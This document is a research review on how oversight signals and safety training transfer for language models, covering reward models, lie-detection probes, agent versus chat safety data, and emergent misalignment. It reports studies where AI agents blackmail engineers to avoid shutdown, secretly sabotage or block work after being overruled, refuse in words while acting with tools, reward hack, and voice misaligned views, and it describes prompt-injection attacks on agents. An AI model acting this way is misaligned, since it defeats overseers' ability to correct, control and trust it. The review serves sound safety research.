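Later work has tested transfer between datasets meant to measure the same quality. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained strong reward models on labels from weaker ones, using one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness at a time, then compared each strong model with its weak teacher on other datasets of the same kind. One strong model trained on a helpfulness dataset beat its teacher by 4.69 points on a second dataset but fell 2.61 points behind on a third, even with a training method designed to improve transfer. The method, which penalizes the strong model for moving far from its pretrained representations, was best or joint best in 41 of 60 comparisons, so it seems worth trying. But an overseer still can't assume that two groups of labellers mean the same thing by "helpful".

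Some reward models transfer about equally well in both directions after accounting for headroom. *MASPRM* (2025) describes graders that score the intermediate steps of a group of cooperating models and guide the models' search for an answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the last column is the gain from the transferred grader divided by the gain from a grader trained on the target.

| Source → target | No grader | Grader trained on source | Grader trained on target | Share of gain |
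|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths → competition maths | 42.5 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 58% |
| Competition maths → school maths | 62.5 | 73.6 | 82.9 | 54% |
| General knowledge → logic | 36.5 | 41.8 | 45.5 | 59% |
| Logic → general knowledge | 60.5 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 59% |

A grader trained on competition maths gave a larger gain in a neighbouring subject than one trained on school maths (11.1 points against 5.4), but school maths did slightly better as a share of the gain from direct training. For an overseer, the more useful result is that a grader trained on a neighbouring subject gave between half and two-thirds of the benefit of direct training.

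*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that bad preferences spread unequally between subjects. In one experiment, each reward model was trained on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was harmful. A model trained on medical pairs preferred the harmful answer in 83% of financial pairs, while a model trained on financial pairs preferred it in 97% of medical pairs. With about 100 test pairs per subject, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the financial data also had at least as strong an effect as the medical data in each of five other subjects, most clearly in relationship advice (90% against 55%). The financial data may simply have had a stronger effect overall, in which case the difference would not tell an overseer much about medicine and finance as subjects. The practical risk is that corrupted labels in one subject can make a grader's judgements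 worse in many others.

The form of the grader may also matter. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey, concludes that graders that write a critique before scoring usually transfer better than those that output only a number. Critique-writing graders cost more to run, but in the comparisons the survey collects, they led by about 3 to 9 points on new subjects and by about 2 to 8 points on the kind of problem they had trained on. They may therefore be better graders in general, rather than especially good at transfer.

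### Probes that read a model's internal activity

An overseer can also train a probe, a simple classifier or predictor that takes a model's internal activity, rather than its answers, as input. Probes need labels too, so the overseer faces the same choice of where to get them.

The clearest one-way pattern comes from a harmless property, the length of an answer. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how many tokens (words or word fragments) a model still had to write. In two artificial datasets, the model had to count up or down to a given number. The other five contained ordinary questions in natural language. The table shows each probe's error for Llama 3.1 8B, divided by the error from always guessing the target's median. A figure below 1 means the probe beats that guess.

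| Probe trained on | Counting up | Counting down | School maths | Exam questions | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting up | 0.30 | 0.84 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 1.49 |
| Counting down | 1.56 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1.37 | 1.48 |
| School maths | 1.11 | 1.27 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| Exam questions | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Long reasoning | 0.85 | 0.86 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Across three models, probes trained on natural text beat the median guess in 29 of 44 transfers to another dataset, while probes trained on counting did so in 2 of 28, both from counting up to counting down. In transfers between the two kinds of data, probes beat the median guess in 10 of 18 cases from natural text to counting and 0 of 22 from counting to natural text.

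Merzouk and colleagues suggest that in the counting data, the number in the prompt alone determines the length. A probe can fit such data with any signal that tracks that number, even one that doesn't predict length on other prompts. To fit natural questions, the probe has to find a signal that works for many kinds of prompt. For the same reason, labels on false figures alone could not teach a model to count false quotations.

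The counting datasets were also smaller, with 301 training examples each, while the others had up to 10,000. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the long-reasoning dataset had only about 500 usable examples for Llama and its probe still transferred to both counting tasks. The school maths dataset had over 7,000, but its probe transferred only to exam questions. This also shows that natural text isn't always a good source, and variety probably matters more.

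With probes for lies, transfer often fails in both directions. Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest statement, so guessing scores 0.5. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but nearly all of them failed on flattering lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, scoring about 0.55. Probes trained on flattering lies also failed on the five types.

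Training on a third kind of lie made a probe worse than guessing. Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on this data scored about 0.28 on the five ordinary types of lie. Much of what it had learned was evidently to associate true statements with lying, because the statements labeled as lies in its training data were true.

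A single probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so the model does hold a general signal that the narrow training sets failed to isolate. Ying and colleagues could also predict transfer almost perfectly from the angle between two probes. If w_A and w_B are the probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the internal activity on the test data, the measure is

(w_A · Σw_B) ÷ √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)].

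This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle, which gives equal weight to directions in which the activity hardly varies. Swapping the two probes doesn't change the formula, so any difference between the two directions of transfer must come from the test data in Σ. Computing w_B requires labels from the target, so the measure can explain transfer between tasks that an overseer can label but can't predict transfer to a task that nobody can label.

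More labels of the same kind may not help. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), probes with the most data and full access to the model averaged 0.99 on the type of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on new types. Adding data lowered the average score on new types by 0.015 to 0.028, probably because the probes more closely fitted details of the training lies, such as signs of an instruction to lie.

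Perfect transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) reports a score of 1.000 for all six transfers between lies about three subjects, but every subject used the same template, which the probe may have detected instead of the lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists other shortcuts that researchers have found probes using, including negation, writing style and how probable the text is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data, which affects how well they separate lying from such cues.

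An overseer who wants a lie detector should therefore label several kinds of lie, including some where the obvious cue is misleading, and keep at least one kind out of the training data to use as a test. The overseer should also repeat the test after each round of training on the model itself. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary false statements scored 0.74 on flattering lies in the pretrained version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, but only 0.62 in the version trained for chat.

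## Choosing between chats, agent scenarios and written principles

Most of the oversight data discussed so far is questions and answers, which a person can often judge quickly. But developers increasingly use the same models as agents, which read files, send emails and run code over many steps. An overseer who wants an agent to behave well can label ordinary chats, build practice scenarios in which a model acts as an agent, or write documents that explain how it should behave. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that a small set of chats giving people ethical advice improved Claude's behaviour as an agent as much as a set of agent scenarios 28 times as large did. The quality of the answers explains much of this gain, and Anthropic did not report whether training on the scenarios improves advice, so the result is only limited evidence in favour of labelling chats.

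### What changes when a model can act

An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model information and carries out the commands it writes. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give the example of a model whose developer is about to replace it. In a chat, someone tells the model about the replacement in a short message, points out that it could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. As an agent, the same model would find the news in an email, among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a folder of deployment files, and nobody would mention that it could copy itself.

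The agent therefore has to notice the problem as well as respond to it properly. It also has far more options than "yes" and "no", and several steps that each look harmless can add up to serious harm. The scaffold affects the model's behaviour too, by giving it a memory, prompting it to plan and reporting the result of each action. In *ClawSafety* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), attacks hidden in files, emails and web pages succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 between 40.0% and 48.6% of the time, depending on which of three scaffolds it ran in. Even training on agent scenarios may therefore not carry over fully to a scaffold that someone else builds.

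### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model can refuse a harmful request in its written reply and carry it out with a tool in the same turn. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measures this. It also cites an earlier study in which a browsing agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours, although the model refused the same requests in chat. People had rewritten the prompts for the agent, which may account for part of the difference. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) uses 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three and counts only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model that rarely refuses can't inflate the result. Many of the refused requests still led to unsafe tool calls.

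In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool for fetching it. When a model fetched the page, it also refused in writing 33.6% of the time. Fetching a page does no harm in itself, so some of these cases are less alarming, but on average the models gave a harmful answer after 74.5% of fetches. Counting tool calls alone can also mislead. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven, but gave harmful answers to 67.2% of those requests, mostly without using the tool.

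Nawal and colleagues then tested directly whether chat training changes tool use. They fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with normal answers. The training data included no tool calls. In three models, the share of new harmful requests for which the model fetched a page fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, from starting rates of 70–90%. These models still fetched pages for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

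The other four runs are hard to interpret. Two models stopped fetching pages even for harmless requests, one produced repeated tool-call tokens, and one fetched pages for only 80.7% of harmless requests. Each model also had only one training run. Written refusals can evidently affect tool calls. But a model can also look safer because it has lost the ability to use its tools, so an overseer should also test harmless tasks.

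### What went wrong with Claude 4

In 2025 Anthropic tested models as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas. In some, the agent learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and had the chance to blackmail him. Models from across the industry, including Claude 4, sometimes did. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Claude's safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, whether other training had generalized badly, or whether the safety training had not covered these situations. They now think the lack of coverage was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety data was chat without tool use, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

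Kutasov and colleagues found that better safety data reduced the misbehaviour without any change to the rest of the training, and that further reinforcement learning also reduced it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They suggest that where safety training has gaps, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, some of it from science fiction. This seems plausible, although the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude.

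Another Anthropic study, by MacDiarmid and colleagues in 2025, is a more direct example of chat training not carrying over to agent tasks. Models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned much more broadly. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, standard reinforcement learning from human feedback then made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

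*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that all 19 open models it tested scored poorly on safety when acting as agents, and suggests that their developers' safety training may not carry over to agent tasks. This is weaker evidence, because the models might have scored even worse without that training.

### How advice improved an agent

Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour with honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to do something unethical. The honeypots covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average.

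Training on similar scenarios, the obvious remedy, reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Researchers fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, keeping only those in which it behaved ethically. Selecting the transcripts with Anthropic's reward model worked even worse, probably because the reward model was no better than Claude at recognizing good behaviour in this setting.

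They then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, probably because the stated reasons help rule out other habits that would produce the same action, such as not noticing the temptation.

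In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, the person in charge of cybersecurity for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more than 10% of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks and suggests ways to speed up approval, but declines to choose the threshold. Claude first wrote each response under an instruction to follow its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. Another copy of Claude then rewrote the response to fit the constitution more closely.

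| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios, right action only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Scenarios, with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting | not stated | 19% |
| Advice, rewritten | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice-trained model also did better than the scenario-trained models on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour.

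The smaller dataset would be much easier for people to review. The scenario transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, so 85 million tokens is around 28,000 transcripts. The published advice example is less than half that length, so 3 million tokens would be perhaps two or three thousand conversations, which a small team of experts could read in full.

### Half of the transfer matrix is missing

Readers could easily mistake these results for one-way transfer from advice to agent scenarios. The matrix below shows by how many percentage points each source reduced misbehaviour. The ranges cover the different versions of each dataset.

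| Source | Effect on agent scenarios | Effect on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scenarios | 7 to 21 | not reported |
| Advice | 3 to 21 | not reported |

Without the right-hand column, nobody can calculate a directional asymmetry. Training on scenarios with well-reasoned responses might improve advice just as much.

The comparison within the left-hand column is also less clear than the 28-fold difference in tokens suggests. Without the final rewriting, advice data left misbehaviour at 19%, although Claude had still written the answers with an instruction to follow its constitution. Scenario data written with an extra instruction and no rewriting left it at 3%. Before rewriting, then, the scenarios did much better, though they probably had about ten times as many tokens. Kutasov and colleagues do not report rewriting the scenario responses in the same way. With that rewriting, 3 million tokens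 of scenarios might have worked as well as the rewritten advice did.

An overseer could test whether generalization is one-way by writing equal amounts of advice and scenario data, rewriting both in the same way, and measuring how well each generalizes to the other. Scenario scores alone would be enough to choose data for an agent, unless its chat behaviour also needs to improve.

The little evidence that covers both directions points away from one-way transfer. *Mind the GAP* cites an earlier finding that aligning only a model's words has little influence on its deeds, and vice versa. The earlier study tested deeds only through written scenarios, so its result may not apply to agents with real tools. The result also fits poorly with the large effect of the advice data, unless explaining the reasons for an action transfers better than just endorsing it.

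Reinforcement learning on chats can also improve how models behave as agents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, mixed a small amount of conversation data into an otherwise standard training run at OpenAI. They rewarded the model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in these conversations. The resulting model did better than one trained with the same computing power on 44 of 53 tests, which included tests of harmful behaviour by agents and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Even when the trait data covered only health, the model improved on tests of deception and reward hacking. But the number of improved tests doesn't show how large the gains were for agents.

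### Why training on a test makes it less informative

If an overseer trains a model on scenarios like those in a test, the model can pass by learning how to behave in that kind of scenario. Suppose the overseer thinks there is an even chance that a new model is broadly safe, and that a safe model passes the blackmail test 95% of the time while an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to

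0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%.

After training on blackmail scenarios, an unsafe model might pass 90% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

The figures are invented, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained it on artificial honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the honeypots. The two models differ in other ways, so the honeypots may not explain the whole gap.

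Using a test to choose between datasets also makes the test less reliable, though probably less so than training on it does. Kutasov and colleagues compared many datasets by their scores on the honeypots, so the best dataset's 1% may be partly luck. Its good result on the broader assessment is more reassuring. An overseer should keep at least one test that isn't used for training or for choosing the data. Training directly on the test distribution makes more sense when the only aim is to fix a narrow fault, such as weakness to one known trick.

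*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other kinds of misconduct, found after Anthropic had reported much better results on blackmail. In one scenario, an agent working at an AI lab objects to an experiment and the team overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. None of the Claude models interfered secretly, but Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, and told the team. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produce failures, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. They are still a good reason not to treat a low blackmail rate as evidence of good behaviour in general.

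### Documents, stories and unused tools

An overseer can also describe good behaviour instead of demonstrating it. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write documents about its constitution in the style of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on this text as they would on pretraining text, and then on ordinary chats. With a large set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The advice experiment used a different starting model and a different test, so the two results don't show which kind of data is better.

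In one experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues wrote them to show good reasoning and emotional balance, but they are unsure whether those features matter or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would work as well.

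The model learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chats, though the difference was smaller on open-ended questions about values. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks, but it was incomplete because the model still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what it believes itself.

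Adding tools to existing chats takes less work than building full agent scenarios. Most of Anthropic's safety exercises for reinforcement learning consisted of a harmful request with little or no background. Kutasov and colleagues kept the requests but varied the background instructions more and added descriptions of tools the model could call, none of them useful for the task. Scores on the honeypots then improved somewhat faster during training. They changed the tools and the instructions together, so either could be responsible. Since this approach needs no new user requests, it is worth trying first.

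### Explaining the principles before showing the behaviour

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on documents can change what it later learns from chats. A model spec is a written description of how a model should behave, and midtraining is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained two copies of a model on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses. The first copy's documents explained it as a preference for affordable things, and the second copy's as a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on the same chats about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American opinions.

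They then used the method to prevent agents from misbehaving. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. The chats were single exchanges without tools. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in scenarios where an email agent discovers that its company may replace it.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 68% | 54% |
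| Chats with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

With the documents, the overseer also needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats to get a similar result. But the documents' advantage can disappear when chats are plentiful. With enough chats that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached almost zero misbehaviour without any documents.

Explaining the reasons for rules helped here too. With a spec that only listed rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules as a justification for harm in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, while adding explanations of about the same total length reduced it to 2%.

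In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) reproduced the main result but found it fragile. In their runs, Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved 6% of the time after training on documents and chats, and 44% after training on chats alone. When 2% of the chats showed behaviour that contradicted the spec, the rates rose to 31% with documents and 65% without them. When 20% of the chats did, the model trained on documents misbehaved 67% of the time, the same rate as the starting model. Documents are therefore a poor substitute for checking labels, especially if graders make the same mistake repeatedly.

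The cheese result was also inconsistent across models. Documents might simply make a model more pro-American whatever the chats contain. To show that the documents changed what it learned from the chats, the two together must do more than the sum of their separate effects:

T(both) − T(chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither) > 0,

where T measures how strongly the model shows the trait. Across six models and two traits, Baines and colleagues found clear evidence of this in six of 12 cases, marginal evidence in one and none in the other five.

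In a separate experiment, they invented a shipping world in which a model assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model on documents about the charter and then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. When asked, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally. An auditor who only asked about its principles would have missed the change. (The order in which a rule is stated can cause a similar gap between explaining it and following it.)

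Documents also did not reliably teach rules that no example demonstrated. When the examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, one model followed the other two 53% of the time with documents about the charter and 19% without them. For another model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' worked cases of the two rules with general descriptions. An overseer should probably demonstrate any rule that matters.

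OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) found even less transfer. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, on about 340 million tokens of documents describing AIs that behave well. The model improved on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but its average score on agent tests was no different from that of a model trained without the documents. One likely reason is that the later training contained no safety data. Li and colleagues also found that training on documents alone achieved far less than training on documents and then chats.

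Documents may be particularly ineffective at replacing something the model already believes. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping to prevent broader misalignment when the model later learned to cheat. The model endorsed this view, even when challenged, but after it learned to cheat it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. A different set of documents, which linked cheating to particular ethical stances, did lead the model to adopt those stances. A model's agreement with a document is therefore weak evidence about how later training will generalize.

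### Which data to buy

Advice chats are a good type of data to start with when people can judge the answers and explain what makes them good. The budget should allow for careful rewriting, which accounted for most of the difference between 19% and 1% in Anthropic's experiment. The overseer can add unused tools to existing chats at the same time, but should judge success by what the model does in agent tests, because a model that refuses politely in chat can still make harmful tool calls.

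Agent scenarios are worth their higher cost when the desired behaviour depends on actions that a chat can't show, such as checking a file before deleting it, and when a model's skill with tools has generalized further than its care in using them. They are expensive partly because many attempts fail. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) reports that 914 computer tasks containing a hidden risk yielded only 460 transcripts in which the model both recognized the risk and finished the task safely. If the budget covers only a few good scenarios, an overseer may do better to keep them for testing than to train on them.

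Overseers also need to check model-written scenarios for more than harmful actions. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on artificial agent transcripts that included harmful actions raised its rate of leaking confidential information from 4.6% to 24.9%. Fine-tuning on similar transcripts generated to be harmless still raised it to 15.5%. An overseer should train a trial copy of the model on a sample of such data and run safety tests unrelated to the sample before using the rest.

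Written principles are most useful when there are many situations to cover and few good chats. They should explain the reasons for each rule. The overseer should then add demonstrations and remove any examples that contradict the principles. If thousands of well-reasoned chats are already available, more documents may add little, and the money is probably better spent on demonstrating rules that the chats leave out.

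## Allowing for skills that spread further than safe conduct

Training can improve both an agent's skills and how safely it acts, but the two may not transfer equally well to the same new task. An agent that has learned to create customer accounts and to warn users about invalid email addresses might successfully create a new kind of record but leave out the warning. There is fairly good evidence that skill often spreads further than safe conduct. It is harder to tell whether bad conduct spreads further than good, because most experiments start from a model that already behaves well.

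### Copying a safe teacher

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor et al., 2026) compares agents that learn by imitation. One copies a teacher that completes tasks safely, which means avoiding forbidden situations, coping with disturbances, or both. Another copies a teacher that ignores safety. After both agents train on some tasks, the researchers measure how far each agent's actions differ from its own teacher's on new tasks. They use this imitation error instead of reward because safety requirements can change how much reward any agent could earn.

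Slutzky and colleagues argue that the right safe action changes more sharply from one task to the next. They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, which for a function f is the largest value of

|f(p) − f(q)| ÷ |p − q|

over all pairs of different inputs p and q. If two tasks that differ by 0.1 need actions that differ by 2, the constant is at least 20. An agent that has seen only some tasks has to guess the actions for the rest, and guessing is harder when the function is steep.

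Their proof concerns linear control, and a version with one dimension gives the idea. Let x be a drone's distance from its course, u its correction and w a gust of wind:

next x = 0.1·x + u + w.

The penalty at each step is q·x² + u², and the task is the number q, which sets how much deviations matter. The unsafe teacher minimizes the average penalty under random, independent gusts, while the safe teacher minimizes the penalty under the worst possible sequence of gusts with a fixed total energy. In both cases, the best correction is −k·x for some number k.

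| Task | Best k for random gusts | Best k for worst-case gusts |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| q = 0.045 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| q = 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.100 |

The effect of a random gust has almost faded by the next step, so correcting it is hardly worthwhile for any of these tasks. The worst gusts all push the same way, so deviations build up and the best correction depends much more on q. The Lipschitz constant is 11 times as large for the safe teacher.

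For many dimensions, and under some technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

L_safe ≥ α³ ÷ [‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × L_unsafe.

Here L is the Lipschitz constant. A describes how much of a deviation remains after each step, B how strongly corrections act, and R how heavily they are penalized. α, which is at most 1, measures how well the extremes of these matrices align. In the drone example the factor is 1 ÷ (0.1 × 6), or about 1.7, so the theorem guarantees much less than the true ratio of 11. The factor grows without limit as ‖A‖ shrinks. It can also fall below 1, and then the theorem does not guarantee that the safe function is steeper, though it was consistently steeper in simulations.

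### From linear control to language models

The table gives average imitation errors from three experiments. Their scales differ, so only comparisons within an experiment are meaningful.

| Experiment | Teacher | Error on trained tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| | Unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
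| | Safe, copes with disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| | Unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer-management software | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the quadcopter experiment, a small neural network learned to fly to target positions. In the last experiment, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small language model, learned to operate customer-management software by copying GPT-5.2. The safe teacher was GPT-5.2 with safety requirements in its prompt, such as telling users before saving personal information. The gap on new tasks was much smaller for the language model than for the other agents, but still larger than the variation between runs.

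The theorem alone is weak evidence about language models. The distance between two written tasks depends on how the model represents them, so pretraining might turn a steep function into a gentle one. The proof also covers only disturbances, not forbidden situations. And some safe behaviour is simpler than the skill it limits. For example, an agent that refuses every request has a Lipschitz constant of zero. The theorem mainly shows that safety can generalize badly even when the agent has learned the safe teacher's behaviour perfectly on every training task.

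The customer-management experiment is more direct evidence, but it measured imitation error, not the rate of unsafe actions. It also had no teacher with an equally complicated requirement unrelated to safety, such as a house style for records, so perhaps any extra requirement that varies with the task transfers badly. Whether or not the poor transfer is specific to safety, it would be a reason to give the next safety demonstration on a new task instead of one the training set already covers well.

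Safe conduct can also fail when the task stays the same. In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) found that a model's refusals can weaken when requests arrive in an unfamiliar code that it has learned to read.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Emergent misalignment suggests that bad conduct can spread widely. In the best-known demonstration, Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no comment (*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, 2026). The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, up from 0% before fine-tuning. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AIs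 should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Three controls did not produce similar behaviour: training on secure code, training to comply with harmful requests, and training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it. The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so an overseer who tested only refusals would probably have missed the problem.

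Training on number sequences, like training on insecure code, can make a model misaligned. Betley and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on sequences that the model had written when instructed to be evil, and these often included numbers such as 666. Misalignment was strongest when the test questions had the same format as the training data. Betley and colleagues caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

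Stopping training early does not look like a simple remedy. In an open Qwen coding model, the insecure-code and secure-code versions began to differ on coding before they differed on the unrelated questions, at about 40 training steps. But the coding behaviour was still developing after that point, so stopping there would have left the narrow task only partly learned.

### Reversing it with good data

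A small amount of good data can remove much of this misbehaviour. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) started with a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Fine-tuning it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice, though unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%.

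The repair was incomplete. Even after more training, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to their original level on a wider set of tests. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. An overseer who checked only general questions could have missed this and concluded that the model repaired with health advice was fully repaired.

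The speed of such repairs is also uncertain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, researchers trained a Qwen model alternately on risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 financial questions. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and even protect it against a second round of training on risky answers. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. This does not refute Wang and colleagues' result, which comes from a different model and dataset, but anyone repeating their experiment should match the answer lengths.

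### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

Training a model to write insecure code often changes its other behavior too, although in principle it could change nothing else. A small example suggests why this happens. Suppose the model's tendency to misbehave is g + 0.5·s on coding prompts and g on all other prompts, where g and s are the strengths of a general habit and a habit specific to code. Both start at zero, and training on insecure code raises the tendency on coding prompts to 1.

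| Solution | g | s | Tendency on code | Tendency elsewhere | Size of change, g² + s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Narrow | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

Both solutions fit the training data perfectly. Gradient descent reaches the broad solution because each step changes g twice as much as s, and nothing in the data penalizes the spread to other prompts. The example assumes that the general habit influences code more strongly, which may be true if pretraining has given the model a well-developed representation of malicious or reckless characters.

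It may also explain why the repair is incomplete. Training on good health advice reduces the tendency elsewhere to zero, which removes g but leaves s at 0.4, so a tendency of 0.2 remains on code. Training on secure code reduces g and s together to zero.

Some evidence from real models supports this account. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that is active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. Rewarding wrong answers through reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment, although a reward carries far less information than a written example. They take this as a sign that the broad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

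According to Intelligibberish's blog post *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one and was more robust to perturbations. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a model to a narrower solution by changing the learning schedule. They found no strong run that behaved better in general while fitting the narrow data equally well.

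Intervening on the model's internal activity during training may work better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that completely blocking persona-related directions kept the broad misbehaviour from returning in a second pass over the data. Earlier methods that only penalized such directions failed because training still produced the misbehaviour in ways the penalties didn't cover.

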